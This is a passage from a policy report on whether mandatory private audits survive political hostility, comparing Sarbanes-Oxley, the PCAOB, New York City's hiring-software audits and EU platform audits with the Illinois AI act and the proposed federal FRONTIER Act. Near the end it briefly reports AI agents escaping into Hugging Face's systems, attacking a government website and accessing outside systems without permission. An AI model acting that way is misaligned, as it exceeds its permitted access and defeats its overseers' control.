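| March 2020 | SEC | Those with revenue under $100 million and a float under $700 million |
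| May 2026 (proposal) | SEC | Those with a float under $2 billion, and all newly listed companies for at least five years |

Both parties made these cuts, and a researcher who looked only for repeals after a change of party would have missed all of them. Democrats controlled the House, the Senate and the White House in 2010, and that year's exemption was part of the law that created the CFPB and tightened financial regulation in most other respects. The JOBS Act, which contained the 2012 exemption, passed the House by 380 votes to 41 and the Senate by 73 to 26. An SEC with a Republican majority made the 2020 change, which exempted a little over 500 companies.

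The latest proposal goes further than any of the earlier cuts. Only companies with a float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years would still need the audit (Goodwin, *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*, 2026). Every newly listed company would be exempt for at least five years, however large its float (Cooley, *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations*, 2026). *SEC Proposes Significant Amendments to Filer Status and Disclosure Requirements* (Brentani, 2026) connects the plan to the SEC chairman's "Make IPOs Great Again" agenda, which aims to persuade more companies to list their shares.

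According to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*, the SEC estimates that 80.8 percent of about 6,000 companies would be exempt from the audit requirement, though many already are. FilePoint (2026), a company that sells filing services, notes that the group with the largest floats would shrink from 35.4 percent of companies to 19.2 percent. That change alone would release about 970 companies from the requirement and leave about 1,150 subject to it.

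#### What the audits changed

The exemptions gave researchers a way to measure the audits' effect, because companies just above and just below the $75 million line are otherwise much alike. Peter Iliev compared them in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010). Companies above the line reported their earnings more cautiously, which suggests the rules discouraged companies from inflating earnings. Their audit fees roughly doubled, and on balance the rules lowered the market value of small companies.

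Some companies changed their behavior to stay exempt. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman found in a 2009 paper, *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, that companies near the exemption threshold invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders, which kept their public float down.

A later study was more favorable to the audits. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014 but lost $719 million in earnings by leaving weak controls uncorrected. It also found that share prices were slow to reflect another $935 million of bad news. These totals depend on an estimate of how many exempt companies had unreported weaknesses. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, also found in 2013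 that exempt companies had to correct their published accounts more often than companies that had the audit. However, small companies may have weaker accounts for other reasons.

So the audits probably did some good, but their cost was hard for the smallest companies to justify. Supporters of the exemptions can also argue that the exempt companies account for little of investors' money. The 2026 proposal would exempt four in five companies from section 404(b), but Hunton says the companies that would still need the audits represent 93.5 percent of the total public float.

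This defense works less well for AI. A small company's accounting fraud can hurt only its investors and creditors, so the company's size roughly limits the harm. A developer with modest revenue could still train a model that helps someone build a weapon, particularly as computing becomes cheaper. And if only ten companies met the Illinois threshold, raising it from $500 million in revenue to a few billion could remove several of them. Such an amendment would change a single number in the act, and its sponsors could present it as relief for smaller firms.

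Defenders of audit laws can make audits cheaper, which is a better remedy than exempting companies. In 2007 the PCAOB replaced its first standard for section 404 audits with one that required auditors to concentrate on the riskiest controls and do less at simpler companies. An SEC study two years later found that the average compliance cost had fallen by about a fifth, from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. The change came too late to preserve the audit requirement for small companies, whose lobbyists had already spent years citing the early cost figures. An AI audit law would therefore benefit from starting with limited audits and expanding them once their cost is known.

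### The board that inspects the auditors

Before 2002, American accounting firms mostly reviewed one another's work. The PCAOB took over that job. It registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects a sample of audits and can fine or bar auditors. It is formally a private nonprofit corporation, but the SEC appoints its five members and approves its rules, and the courts treat it as part of the government for constitutional purposes.

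Congress tried to protect members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) by letting the SEC dismiss them only for good cause. An advocacy group and a small Nevada accounting firm that the board had inspected challenged this rule in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*. In June 2010 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the protection was unconstitutional, because the SEC's commissioners were also understood to be removable only for cause, which put two layers of job protection between the president and the board. The Court struck out only the removal rule, so the board kept its powers, but the SEC could now dismiss its members without cause.

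The SEC later used that ruling politically. It replaced the entire board in December 2017, during Trump's first year in office. Under President Biden, it dismissed the chairman, William Duhnke, in June 2021 and invited applications for all five seats. Duhnke's successor, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 after the new SEC chairman, Paul Atkins, asked her to resign. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) named Demetrios Logothetis as chairman along with three new members, so only one member of the previous board remained. Logothetis had spent forty years at EY, one of the largest firms the board inspects. Mark Calabria, one of the three new members, came from the White House budget office and had been advising the director of the CFPB.

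In 2025 the House went further and voted to abolish the board. Its version of that year's budget bill, which passed 215 to 214, would have moved the board's duties to the SEC and ended the fee that pays for it. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, concluded that the clause was not mainly about the budget and so needed 60 votes. Republicans did not have 60 votes, so the board survived. The same bill's cut to the CFPB's funding became law.

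A fee on listed companies and brokers funds the board, so Congress doesn't have to appropriate the money. But the SEC must approve both the budget and the fee every year. The 2026 budget was $362.1 million, which the SEC (2026) describes as a 9.4 percent cut, and the board chairman's pay fell by 52 percent. SEC chairman Atkins said the fee "functions as a tax" on the companies. In November the board approved a $350 million budget for 2027 (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), which would be about 12 percent below the 2025 level, before inflation.

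The PCAOB's work is changing more than its budget. Logothetis asked staff to reconsider both the inspection programme and 2024 quality-control rules that had not yet taken effect, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). The board has since proposed dropping some of those rules, including one that would have made the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August the board was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

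The SEC may also be taking over part of the board's enforcement. In March 2026 it advertised for managers for a new group that would investigate auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) infers that the SEC could become the main enforcer against auditor misconduct, though the SEC has not announced this. A reasonable argument for such a move is that the board must by law keep its investigations secret until they end, which gives accounting firms a reason to drag them out. The SEC has no such restriction.

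#### The duty and the board compared

| Test | The section 404(b) audit | The PCAOB |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | In force since 2004 for larger companies | Open since 2003; the House voted to abolish it in 2025 |
| Mission | The same task, at fewer companies | Still inspects audits, with some rules under review |
| Money | Companies pay their auditors | A fee on companies, which the SEC must approve each year |
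| Leadership and publication | Each company chooses its auditor; the opinion is public | The SEC can replace members at will |
| Effect on companies | More reliable accounts, at a high early cost | Inspectors still find serious faults in many audits |

The requirement for private audits has been steadier than the public board that oversees the auditors. Since 2004 auditors have examined the controls of the largest American companies every year, under presidents of both parties, and a new president has had no easy way to interrupt them. The board has had a new chairman after every change of party in the White House since 2017. This is the best available evidence that private auditors add some durability of their own, though it comes from one statute and an industry that was already large and well organized when Congress passed it, which the AI audit industry is not.

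Audit laws and oversight bodies also depend on each other. The PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46 percent of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39 percent of those it inspected in 2024. Inspectors choose many of these audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, these findings show that a company can obey an audit law every year and get poor audits. If the PCAOB stopped inspecting, the audits would continue, but its inspections would no longer reveal their faults.

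### New York City's unenforced audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers that use such software to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on their websites, and tell applicants that they use it. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

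Few employers appear to have complied with the law. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, about four months after enforcement began. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

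*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) searched more widely, looking for every audit published under the law by early November 2024. Hundreds of hours of searching found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. An industry report found that more than 98 percent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law.

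Nobody can say how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The rules cover software only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same product and reach different answers about whether they need an audit, and outsiders can't see how either one makes decisions. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit might show either that the employer has broken the law or that the law doesn't apply. Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

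Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This can be rational, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, while a published report showing a low ratio could help applicants win a discrimination case worth much more. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, as one would expect if employers mainly published good results.

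#### An agency without the means to enforce

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its commissioner at the time told the city council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The bill became law in the last month of Mayor Bill de Blasio's term, so the next administration had to carry it out. The department took what Mayuga called an "education-first approach" and waited for complaints, but received few.

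The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits.

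These 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. The department's review therefore covered only employers that had made some effort to comply, and it could not detect a company that had posted nothing.

In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to improve how it handles complaints and reviews audits. But it declined to find out why complaints were so rare, to look for violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had found. Those refusals matter more than the promises because applicants rarely know that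 software has rejected them.

#### What a new mayor can revive

Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and appointed Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, to run the department. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450 and to create a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The division will soon give the department some of the AI expertise it had told the council it lacked. This autumn the department warned companies against using algorithms in ways that harm workers.

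Levine can step up enforcement of Local Law 144 without a council vote, and the department could also rewrite its definition of which software the law covers. However, the large cases WilmerHale describes concern delivery workers' pay, not hiring software. Even a willing enforcer has to start with the employers it knows about, and three years of light enforcement have left few records to work from.

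Gerchick and colleagues suggest some practical fixes, including a central public collection of audits, a standard format, and a duty to preserve old reports. They had noticed employers erasing the previous year's audit by posting the new one at the same web address. A city-run collection would also make it immediately clear which employers had stopped filing.

Sarbanes-Oxley offers a stronger remedy. A company covered by section 404(b) must include the auditor's opinion in its annual report to the SEC. Without it, the report is incomplete and the company can lose access to the quickest way of selling new shares. This can happen without an official receiving a complaint or opening a case. Lawmakers could give an AI audit similar force by making it a condition of something developers want, such as public contracts. The Illinois act avoids much of New York's trouble over who is covered because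 it relies on computing power and revenue, which are easier to establish than how much weight a manager gives to a score.

### Auditors and the companies that pay them

In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen would have risked losing both if it had objected too strongly to Enron's accounts. Under nearly every audit mandate, the audited company pays its auditor, and this conflict of interest remains when the government changes.

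Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies still pay their auditors, but management has less control over the payment. An audit committee of directors who are independent of management now hires the auditor and sets its fee. The act also bars audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The lead partner on an audit must step aside after five years. If a member of the audit team takes a job overseeing the company's accounts, the audit firm must wait a year before auditing the company again.

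The act did not force companies to change audit firms. When the PCAOB raised that idea in 2011, companies and accounting firms fought it, and in July 2013 the House voted 321 to 62 to forbid the board from requiring it. The Senate never took up the bill, but the board dropped the idea. Audit firms can thus lobby strongly to keep an audit law while also opposing changes that would make auditors more independent. The EU, by contrast, has required listed companies to change audit firms periodically since 2016.

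The best evidence on how much payment matters comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which already required polluting factories to hire auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment. From more than 450 factories, the researchers randomly chose some for a different system, in which the organizers assigned the auditor, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to recheck some readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

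Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 percent. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories in that group cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of the payment rule from that of the rechecks. It does show that paid auditors can report honestly if the company neither chooses them nor controls their fee. Such a scheme still needs a public body to run the fund and assign the auditors, which a private mandate was supposed to make unnecessary.

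#### How X replaced its auditor

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they meet the act's obligations. Those obligations include assessing and reducing "systemic risks", such as threats to public health or elections. The big accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits.

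X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting instead. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert 2025) reports that FTI was the only auditor in the first round to conclude that a platform had failed its systemic risk duties. FTI found that X had not properly examined how its content recommendations, advertising and moderation contributed to those risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties and hired BDO for the second round.

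BDO gave no conclusion on the obligations for which the European Commission was already investigating X. Auditors had done the same for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round of audits. BDO was following guidance from an industry group whose members include BDO and the large accounting firms. The group advises this because the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. As a result, the public gets no independent opinion on the duties a platform is most likely to have broken.

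Of the 19 platforms, 17 kept their first auditor. X, which had the worst report on systemic risk, was one of the two that switched. X argued that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. Its defenders could also fairly say that changing auditors is normal and that European law requires it for financial audits.

American securities law requires a listed company that dismisses its auditor to announce the dismissal within four business days and disclose any recent disagreement over its accounts. The former auditor must write a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's version. The company can still switch auditors, but it must do so publicly. An AI audit law could adopt the same rule at almost no cost.

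### Checks against a company's own standards

An auditor needs a standard to measure a company against. Section 404(b) auditors use a framework for internal controls that professional accounting bodies published in 1992, ten years before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and have since updated. Auditors under the Digital Services Act had nothing comparable for systemic risks. Albert found that most of them checked whether a platform had documented a process and whether its paperwork matched the act. The act requires a new risk assessment before a platform launches a major feature. Several auditors advised platforms to write a clearer policy on when to do these assessments, but none of them said that a particular feature should have had one.

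The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points out that in some areas the platforms supplied their own benchmarks. A platform that sets low standards can then get a better report than one that sets high standards and sometimes misses them. The auditor under the Illinois act will face a similar difficulty, because it will assess each developer mainly against that developer's own published framework.

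The European audits were nonetheless often critical. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports that 84 percent of platforms received an overall negative opinion in the first round and 83 percent in the second. Opinions on individual obligations were less negative. KPMG audits some of these platforms itself, so it has an interest in the system's reputation.

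| Opinion on individual obligations | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72 percent | 79 percent |
| Positive with comments | 17 percent | 15 percent |
| Negative | 11 percent | 6 percent |

Auditors were toughest where the act is specific. In the second round, 43 percent of reports contained a negative opinion on the requirement that platforms promptly tell people what they decided about a complaint of illegal content and how to challenge the decision. Auditors found no breaches on recommendation systems in that round, though they still wanted more openness about how the systems weigh different factors. It is hard to tell how much of the overall improvement is real. In a single year, Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any platform, probably in part because of how its auditor grouped the obligations.

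*Doing Audits Right?* (2025) describes a cycle in which platforms correct the faults an audit finds, document what they have done and face another evaluation. A poor report does not force a platform to change, however, because Article 37 lets it reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes what it will do instead. X used that option. Pressure to change then has to come from the Commission, which can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

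By January 2026 the Commission had sent 58 requests for information under the act and opened 15 investigations, according to KPMG. Three had ended, two with binding commitments from the platform and one with a €120 million fine, imposed on X in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules. The Commission opened the X case in December 2023, about a year before anyone published an audit, so the audits can't have prompted it. Albert notes that the Commission bases its decisions on its own findings and that the audits can at most add to the facts it considers. A regulator with its own investigators can use private audits for leads, but so far the European audits have not clearly supplied any.

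Defenders of these audits reply that checking a company against its own promises is a reasonable start, and that standards can be added later. They argue that it gives companies a reason to write their promises down, exposes the ones they break, and spares auditors from inventing standards that a court might reject. In July 2025, a previously voluntary EU code of conduct on disinformation became part of the system. Platforms that sign it must have their compliance audited every year, and Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* (2026) says the Commission now treats the code as a benchmark for judging whether platforms are reducing systemic risks.

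Platforms can avoid the code by not signing it, and X had already left an earlier version in 2023. But the code came less than a year after the first audit reports, even though the audit duty began with almost no agreed standards. If Illinois legislators hear in 2027 that AI auditing isn't mature enough to start, they could point to that sequence, though they would also have to accept that the first reports may be nearly as vague as Europe's were.

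## Designs that combine private audits with a government licensing office

Under a law that requires private audits, public officials still have to decide who is competent to audit a frontier developer, set a standard, read the reports and punish companies that refuse to cooperate. Illinois does not license these auditors, which gives a hostile government less to sabotage but makes weak auditors hard to keep out.

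A bill in Congress would create a federal office to license and supervise some of the auditors, much as the PCAOB oversees financial auditors. This could make the audits more reliable, but part of the system would then depend on an office that a later administration could neglect.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, divides developers into three tiers. It totals revenue and spending, including those of affiliates, over the previous 36 months.

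| Tier | Which companies | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Those that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | None required, but they must publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Those that also have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A compliance audit every year |
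| Very large | Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | The yearly audit and continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The spending test covers some companies that the Illinois act would miss. A startup that earned $100 million over three years while spending $2 billion on AI would need a federal audit but not an Illinois one.

The bill's yearly audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, and the auditor would not need a federal licence. The bill would give auditors somewhat better access than they have in Illinois, to systems and personnel as well as documents. It is unclear whether officials may see the full audit report. One clause gives them a redacted version, while another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the licensing office the full text.

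An IVO would have to judge whether a developer's precautions meet the bill's standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets this standard if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Nobody can yet make that comparison with much precision, so two honest assessors could reach very different conclusions about the same model.

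The IVO reports at least every six months and sends each report to the government and the company at the same time. The company has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must send the government a summary that includes this opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to file a supplement.

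The bill does not directly require a developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations. A developer can meet the reporting duty by responding on time, even if it rejects the recommendations, though later regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

#### The licensing office and the penalties

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs, revoke their licences and receive most of the reports. The commerce secretary would appoint this official, and the bill does not provide for Senate confirmation or protection from removal. The under secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue rules on safety frameworks and licensing, and could order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time.

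The under secretary may also raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but may not lower them. The under secretary could therefore exempt companies from the audits by regulation but could not extend the audits to more companies, even if cheaper training methods let smaller developers build models with dangerous capabilities.

A developer that breaks the audit or assessment rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Skipping an audit for a year could cost $365 million, compared with at most $3 million in Illinois. The US attorney general can sue, and so can any state attorney general who has opted in to receive reports under the act.

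The commerce secretary would have the strongest power and could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found such a risk would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it by making a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to prison.

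This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It would protect developers from improvised orders, because the secretary would have to give reasons and notify Congress within three days. But if the secretary refused to act, no other federal official could restrict the model on that ground.

The Government Accountability Office would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the AI industry. It works for Congress, so a president could not simply cancel the reports.

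### What the June draft would have done

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft called for audits every six months and made CAISI the licensing office, although CAISI's name, leadership and place in the government were unstable.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
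|---|---|---|
| Licensing office | CAISI | A new under secretary of commerce |
| Frequency of outside checks | Every six months | Yearly audits, plus IVO reports at least every six months for very large developers |
| Can an auditor work without a licence? | No | Yes, for the yearly audit |
| Money for the office | Up to $100 million a year authorized, plus fees | No sum named, and fees only for registering developers |
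| Expiry | CAISI's section ends after three years | None |

The June draft defined an audit as a review by a licensed IVO, covering both a company's compliance and the adequacy of its precautions. If CAISI had issued no licences, nobody could have carried out an audit. The July bill separates the two tasks and lets the compliance audit go ahead without a licensing office. This change probably does more for the bill's durability than any other.

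The draft had a better funding arrangement than the July bill. It would have let CAISI charge fees to IVOs and large developers and spend them without an annual appropriation. The July bill's registration fees can cover only the cost of registration, so Congress would have to fund the licensing work every year.

The three-year sunset would have undone much of that advantage. If the draft had become law in December 2026, CAISI's statutory authority to license IVOs and collect fees would have expired in December 2029, less than a year into the next presidency. To end the program, opponents would only have needed to block a renewal. A required review after three years would give Congress the same chance to correct any mistakes in regulating a young profession, without ending the audits by default.

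### Where the bill stands

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the House has not voted on it. Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

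If the bill lapses with this Congress on 3 January 2027, a new version would probably go to the same committee under different leadership. Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, to replace the Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie. The two main sponsors still disagree about preemption.

Audits are among the less disputed parts of the debate. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that third-party auditing already had support from large developers and safety advocates.

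### How an administration could stall the FRONTIER Act

If the July text became law, an administration that did not want the audits could leave the under secretary's post empty, fill it but issue no licences, or license assessors who ask few difficult questions.

| What the administration does | Duties that continue | Duties that stop | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the post empty from the start | Safety frameworks, yearly audits, public reports on new models | Registration, incident reports to Commerce, IVO assessments | The US attorney general, against developers; would-be IVOs, over the missing rules |
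| Issues no licences | All of the above, plus registration and incident reports | IVO assessments | The same, plus applicants that the office rejects or keeps waiting |
| Licenses weak assessors | All of them, on paper | Serious scrutiny of the largest developers' precautions | Almost nobody, over the quality of an assessment |

#### An empty post

The bill sets no deadline for appointing the under secretary and does not specify who acts if the post is vacant. The secretary could presumably assign the work to someone else, but a secretary who wanted the law to fail would have little reason to do so.

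The duties that the bill places directly on developers would still start on time, because their start dates do not depend on the under secretary's rules. A year after enactment, each large developer would have to follow a published framework and hire an auditor. A developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours about an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury, whether or not the Commerce Department has an office to receive reports.

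Most other reporting would stop while the under secretary's post was empty. Developers file incident reports through a system that the under secretary has to set up, and without that system they would have nowhere to send the reports. The secretary could still issue emergency orders but has to consult the under secretary first, so a developer could argue in court that an order issued during the vacancy was unlawful.

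State attorneys general might not be able to help. The bill lets them opt in under regulations that the under secretary "may" issue, so the administration could leave them without an opt-in procedure and still not miss a deadline. A state could declare by letter that it had opted in and then sue a developer, but a judge would first have to decide whether the letter was valid.

A firm that wanted to become an IVO would have a better case against the government. General administrative law allows a court to order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires, and the bill requires licensing rules within 180 days. The firm could show that missing this deadline kept it from operating as an IVO. A member of the public who wanted safer AI would find it much harder to show a concrete injury.

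An empty office would also inconvenience developers. Starting one year after enactment, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the under secretary. A judge would be unlikely to punish a company for not filing with an office that didn't exist, but the company's lawyers would still prefer to have a working office to file with.

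#### No licences

The bill sets a 180-day deadline for issuing the required rules but no deadline for deciding applications, so an under secretary could issue every rule on time and then approve no applications.

Very large developers do not have to hire an IVO until a year after the under secretary first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement". If the under secretary never licenses such an IVO, the duty never begins. The under secretary could also license one tiny firm and maintain that it was too small to take on a client.

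Rejected applicants could ask a court to review the decision, and those left waiting could complain of unreasonable delay. Either case might take years, and a developer that won might only get the office to reconsider. The developer's one-year period would start only after the office issued a licence.

The first licence therefore matters a great deal, because no clause in the bill ends the duty once it has begun. If President Trump signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the licensing rules would be due in late June 2027. If the under secretary then took six months to license the first IVO, very large developers would have until the end of December 2028 to hire one. The next president takes office three weeks later, so even a short delay would leave the start of the assessments to the next administration.

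A new administration could much more easily decline to issue the first IVO licence than revoke existing ones, because it would need grounds for revocation, such as a misleading plan, a loss of independence or obsolete methods.

#### Weak assessors

Licensing weak assessors would be the hardest tactic to detect or challenge, because the law would still appear to be working. Developers would hire IVOs, reports would arrive every six months, and redacted copies would appear on company websites, even if the assessments were poor.

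An applicant for a license has to describe its methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The under secretary decides whether the methods are adequate, and an expert panel can advise on the decision. Developers then choose among the licensed firms, so even one lenient firm could attract most of the business.

The administration might also have ideological reasons to exclude demanding assessors. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump officials had been suspicious of leading evaluators because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favor slower AI development. An official who shared that suspicion could sincerely reject some of the most experienced applicants as biased.

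The bill would also prevent most lawsuits against a bad assessor. If a model caused a catastrophe, a licensed IVO would be immune from claims for the resulting losses, except for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence, and would lose if the IVO had followed the act and the under secretary's rules, so an IVO that did a poor assessment would be protected if the rules were lax enough to allow it.

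The argument for immunity is reasonable, because liability for a single catastrophe could bankrupt any audit firm, and few would enter the market if they faced it. But immunity makes sense only if the licensing is strict. The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly making misrepresentations but sets no fine. The main punishment is therefore losing its licence, and the official who decides whether to revoke it is the one who approved the firm.

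### Repairs to the licensing system

The simplest fix is a deadline. Congress could require the under secretary to decide every application within, for example, 120 days and to explain each refusal. That would give an applicant a clear case in court, though the litigation over the CFPB shows how long an agency can fight such a case. Treating an application as approved once the deadline passes would avoid the wait for a court ruling, but it would also let an administration license bad assessors by doing nothing.

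A fallback accreditation rule would be stronger. The act could set a fixed date for the first IVO assessments. If no federally licensed firm were available by then, a developer would have to hire an assessor that meets criteria in the statute or that a state has recognized. An administration would gain much less by withholding licences, because the assessments would begin anyway.

California's planned system for recognizing IVOs could supply the assessors. The July bill bars new state obligations on developers, but California's system imposes none, so it could probably survive alongside the federal act. Relying on it would make federal law depend partly on a state agency with its own budget and politics. Developers would reasonably want assurance that the state's criteria would not change during an assessment. Congress could provide this by accepting an assessor's recognition for a fixed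 period.

A fallback would not stop an administration from licensing weak audit firms. The best protection against this is to take the choice of assessor away from the developer, as in the Gujarat experiment, but a hostile administration might control the body that assigns assessors. Random assignment among all qualified firms would make it harder for officials to favor lenient ones.

State enforcement would help most if the US attorney general refused to sue. Congress could let state attorneys general opt in by sending a letter, without waiting for federal regulations. The 26 attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September asked for power to enforce federal AI rules, and some of them would probably use it.

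The July bill also bars states from suing a developer over a violation once the US attorney general has sued over it, and it pauses any state case already under way. A hostile attorney general could file a weak lawsuit and settle it for a small sum, which might end the state's case for good. A better rule would let states continue unless the federal case had produced a penalty that a judge found adequate.

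The size of the penalties gives developers some reason to comply even if nobody is suing. Federal law generally allows five years to sue for civil penalties, so a new attorney general could pursue violations from the previous president's term. At $1 million a day, a developer that went four years without an audit could face up to about $1.46 billion in penalties. The comparable figure in Illinois is $10 million. A judge would probably impose much less than the maximum, but a company's lawyers would still have to take the risk seriously.

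Public reports are the easiest remedy, and the bill already includes them. Developers publish their own audits, so an official cannot withhold them as the White House withheld CAISI's reports. The Government Accountability Office could tell Congress that the under secretary had licensed nobody, or that most IVOs depended on one client. Congress could also require a public list of applications, decisions and waiting times. But publicity doesn't compel anyone to act, as Senator Budd's letter about CAISI's reports showed.

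### Licensed assessors or government reviewers

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped into Hugging Face's systems, which made the choice of examiner more urgent. Other disclosures followed. Eastland mentions an attack by OpenAI agents on an Australian government website, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases of Claude models accessing outside systems without permission. Meta also reported a testing incident.

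OpenAI supported outside audits after the Hugging Face incident, but it had already endorsed the Illinois audit law that spring. A critic could reply that a company under pressure has an interest in favoring auditors it chooses and pays over inspectors who answer to someone else.

If the FRONTIER Act had been fully in operation, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the loss of control, and the under secretary could have ordered an immediate assessment. If the IVO concluded that its earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have had a week to file a supplement. OpenAI would then have had to send the government the IVO's opinion and its own response within three weeks of receiving that opinion. A yearly compliance audit would have done much less, perhaps establishing many months later whether OpenAI had followed its own testing procedures.

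#### The case for licensed private assessors

Obernolte and Trahan favor licensed private assessors for the largest developers. Obernolte argues that the FRONTIER Act would protect people from catastrophic risk while giving companies clear rules. Franklin adds that it would leave most AI developers alone.

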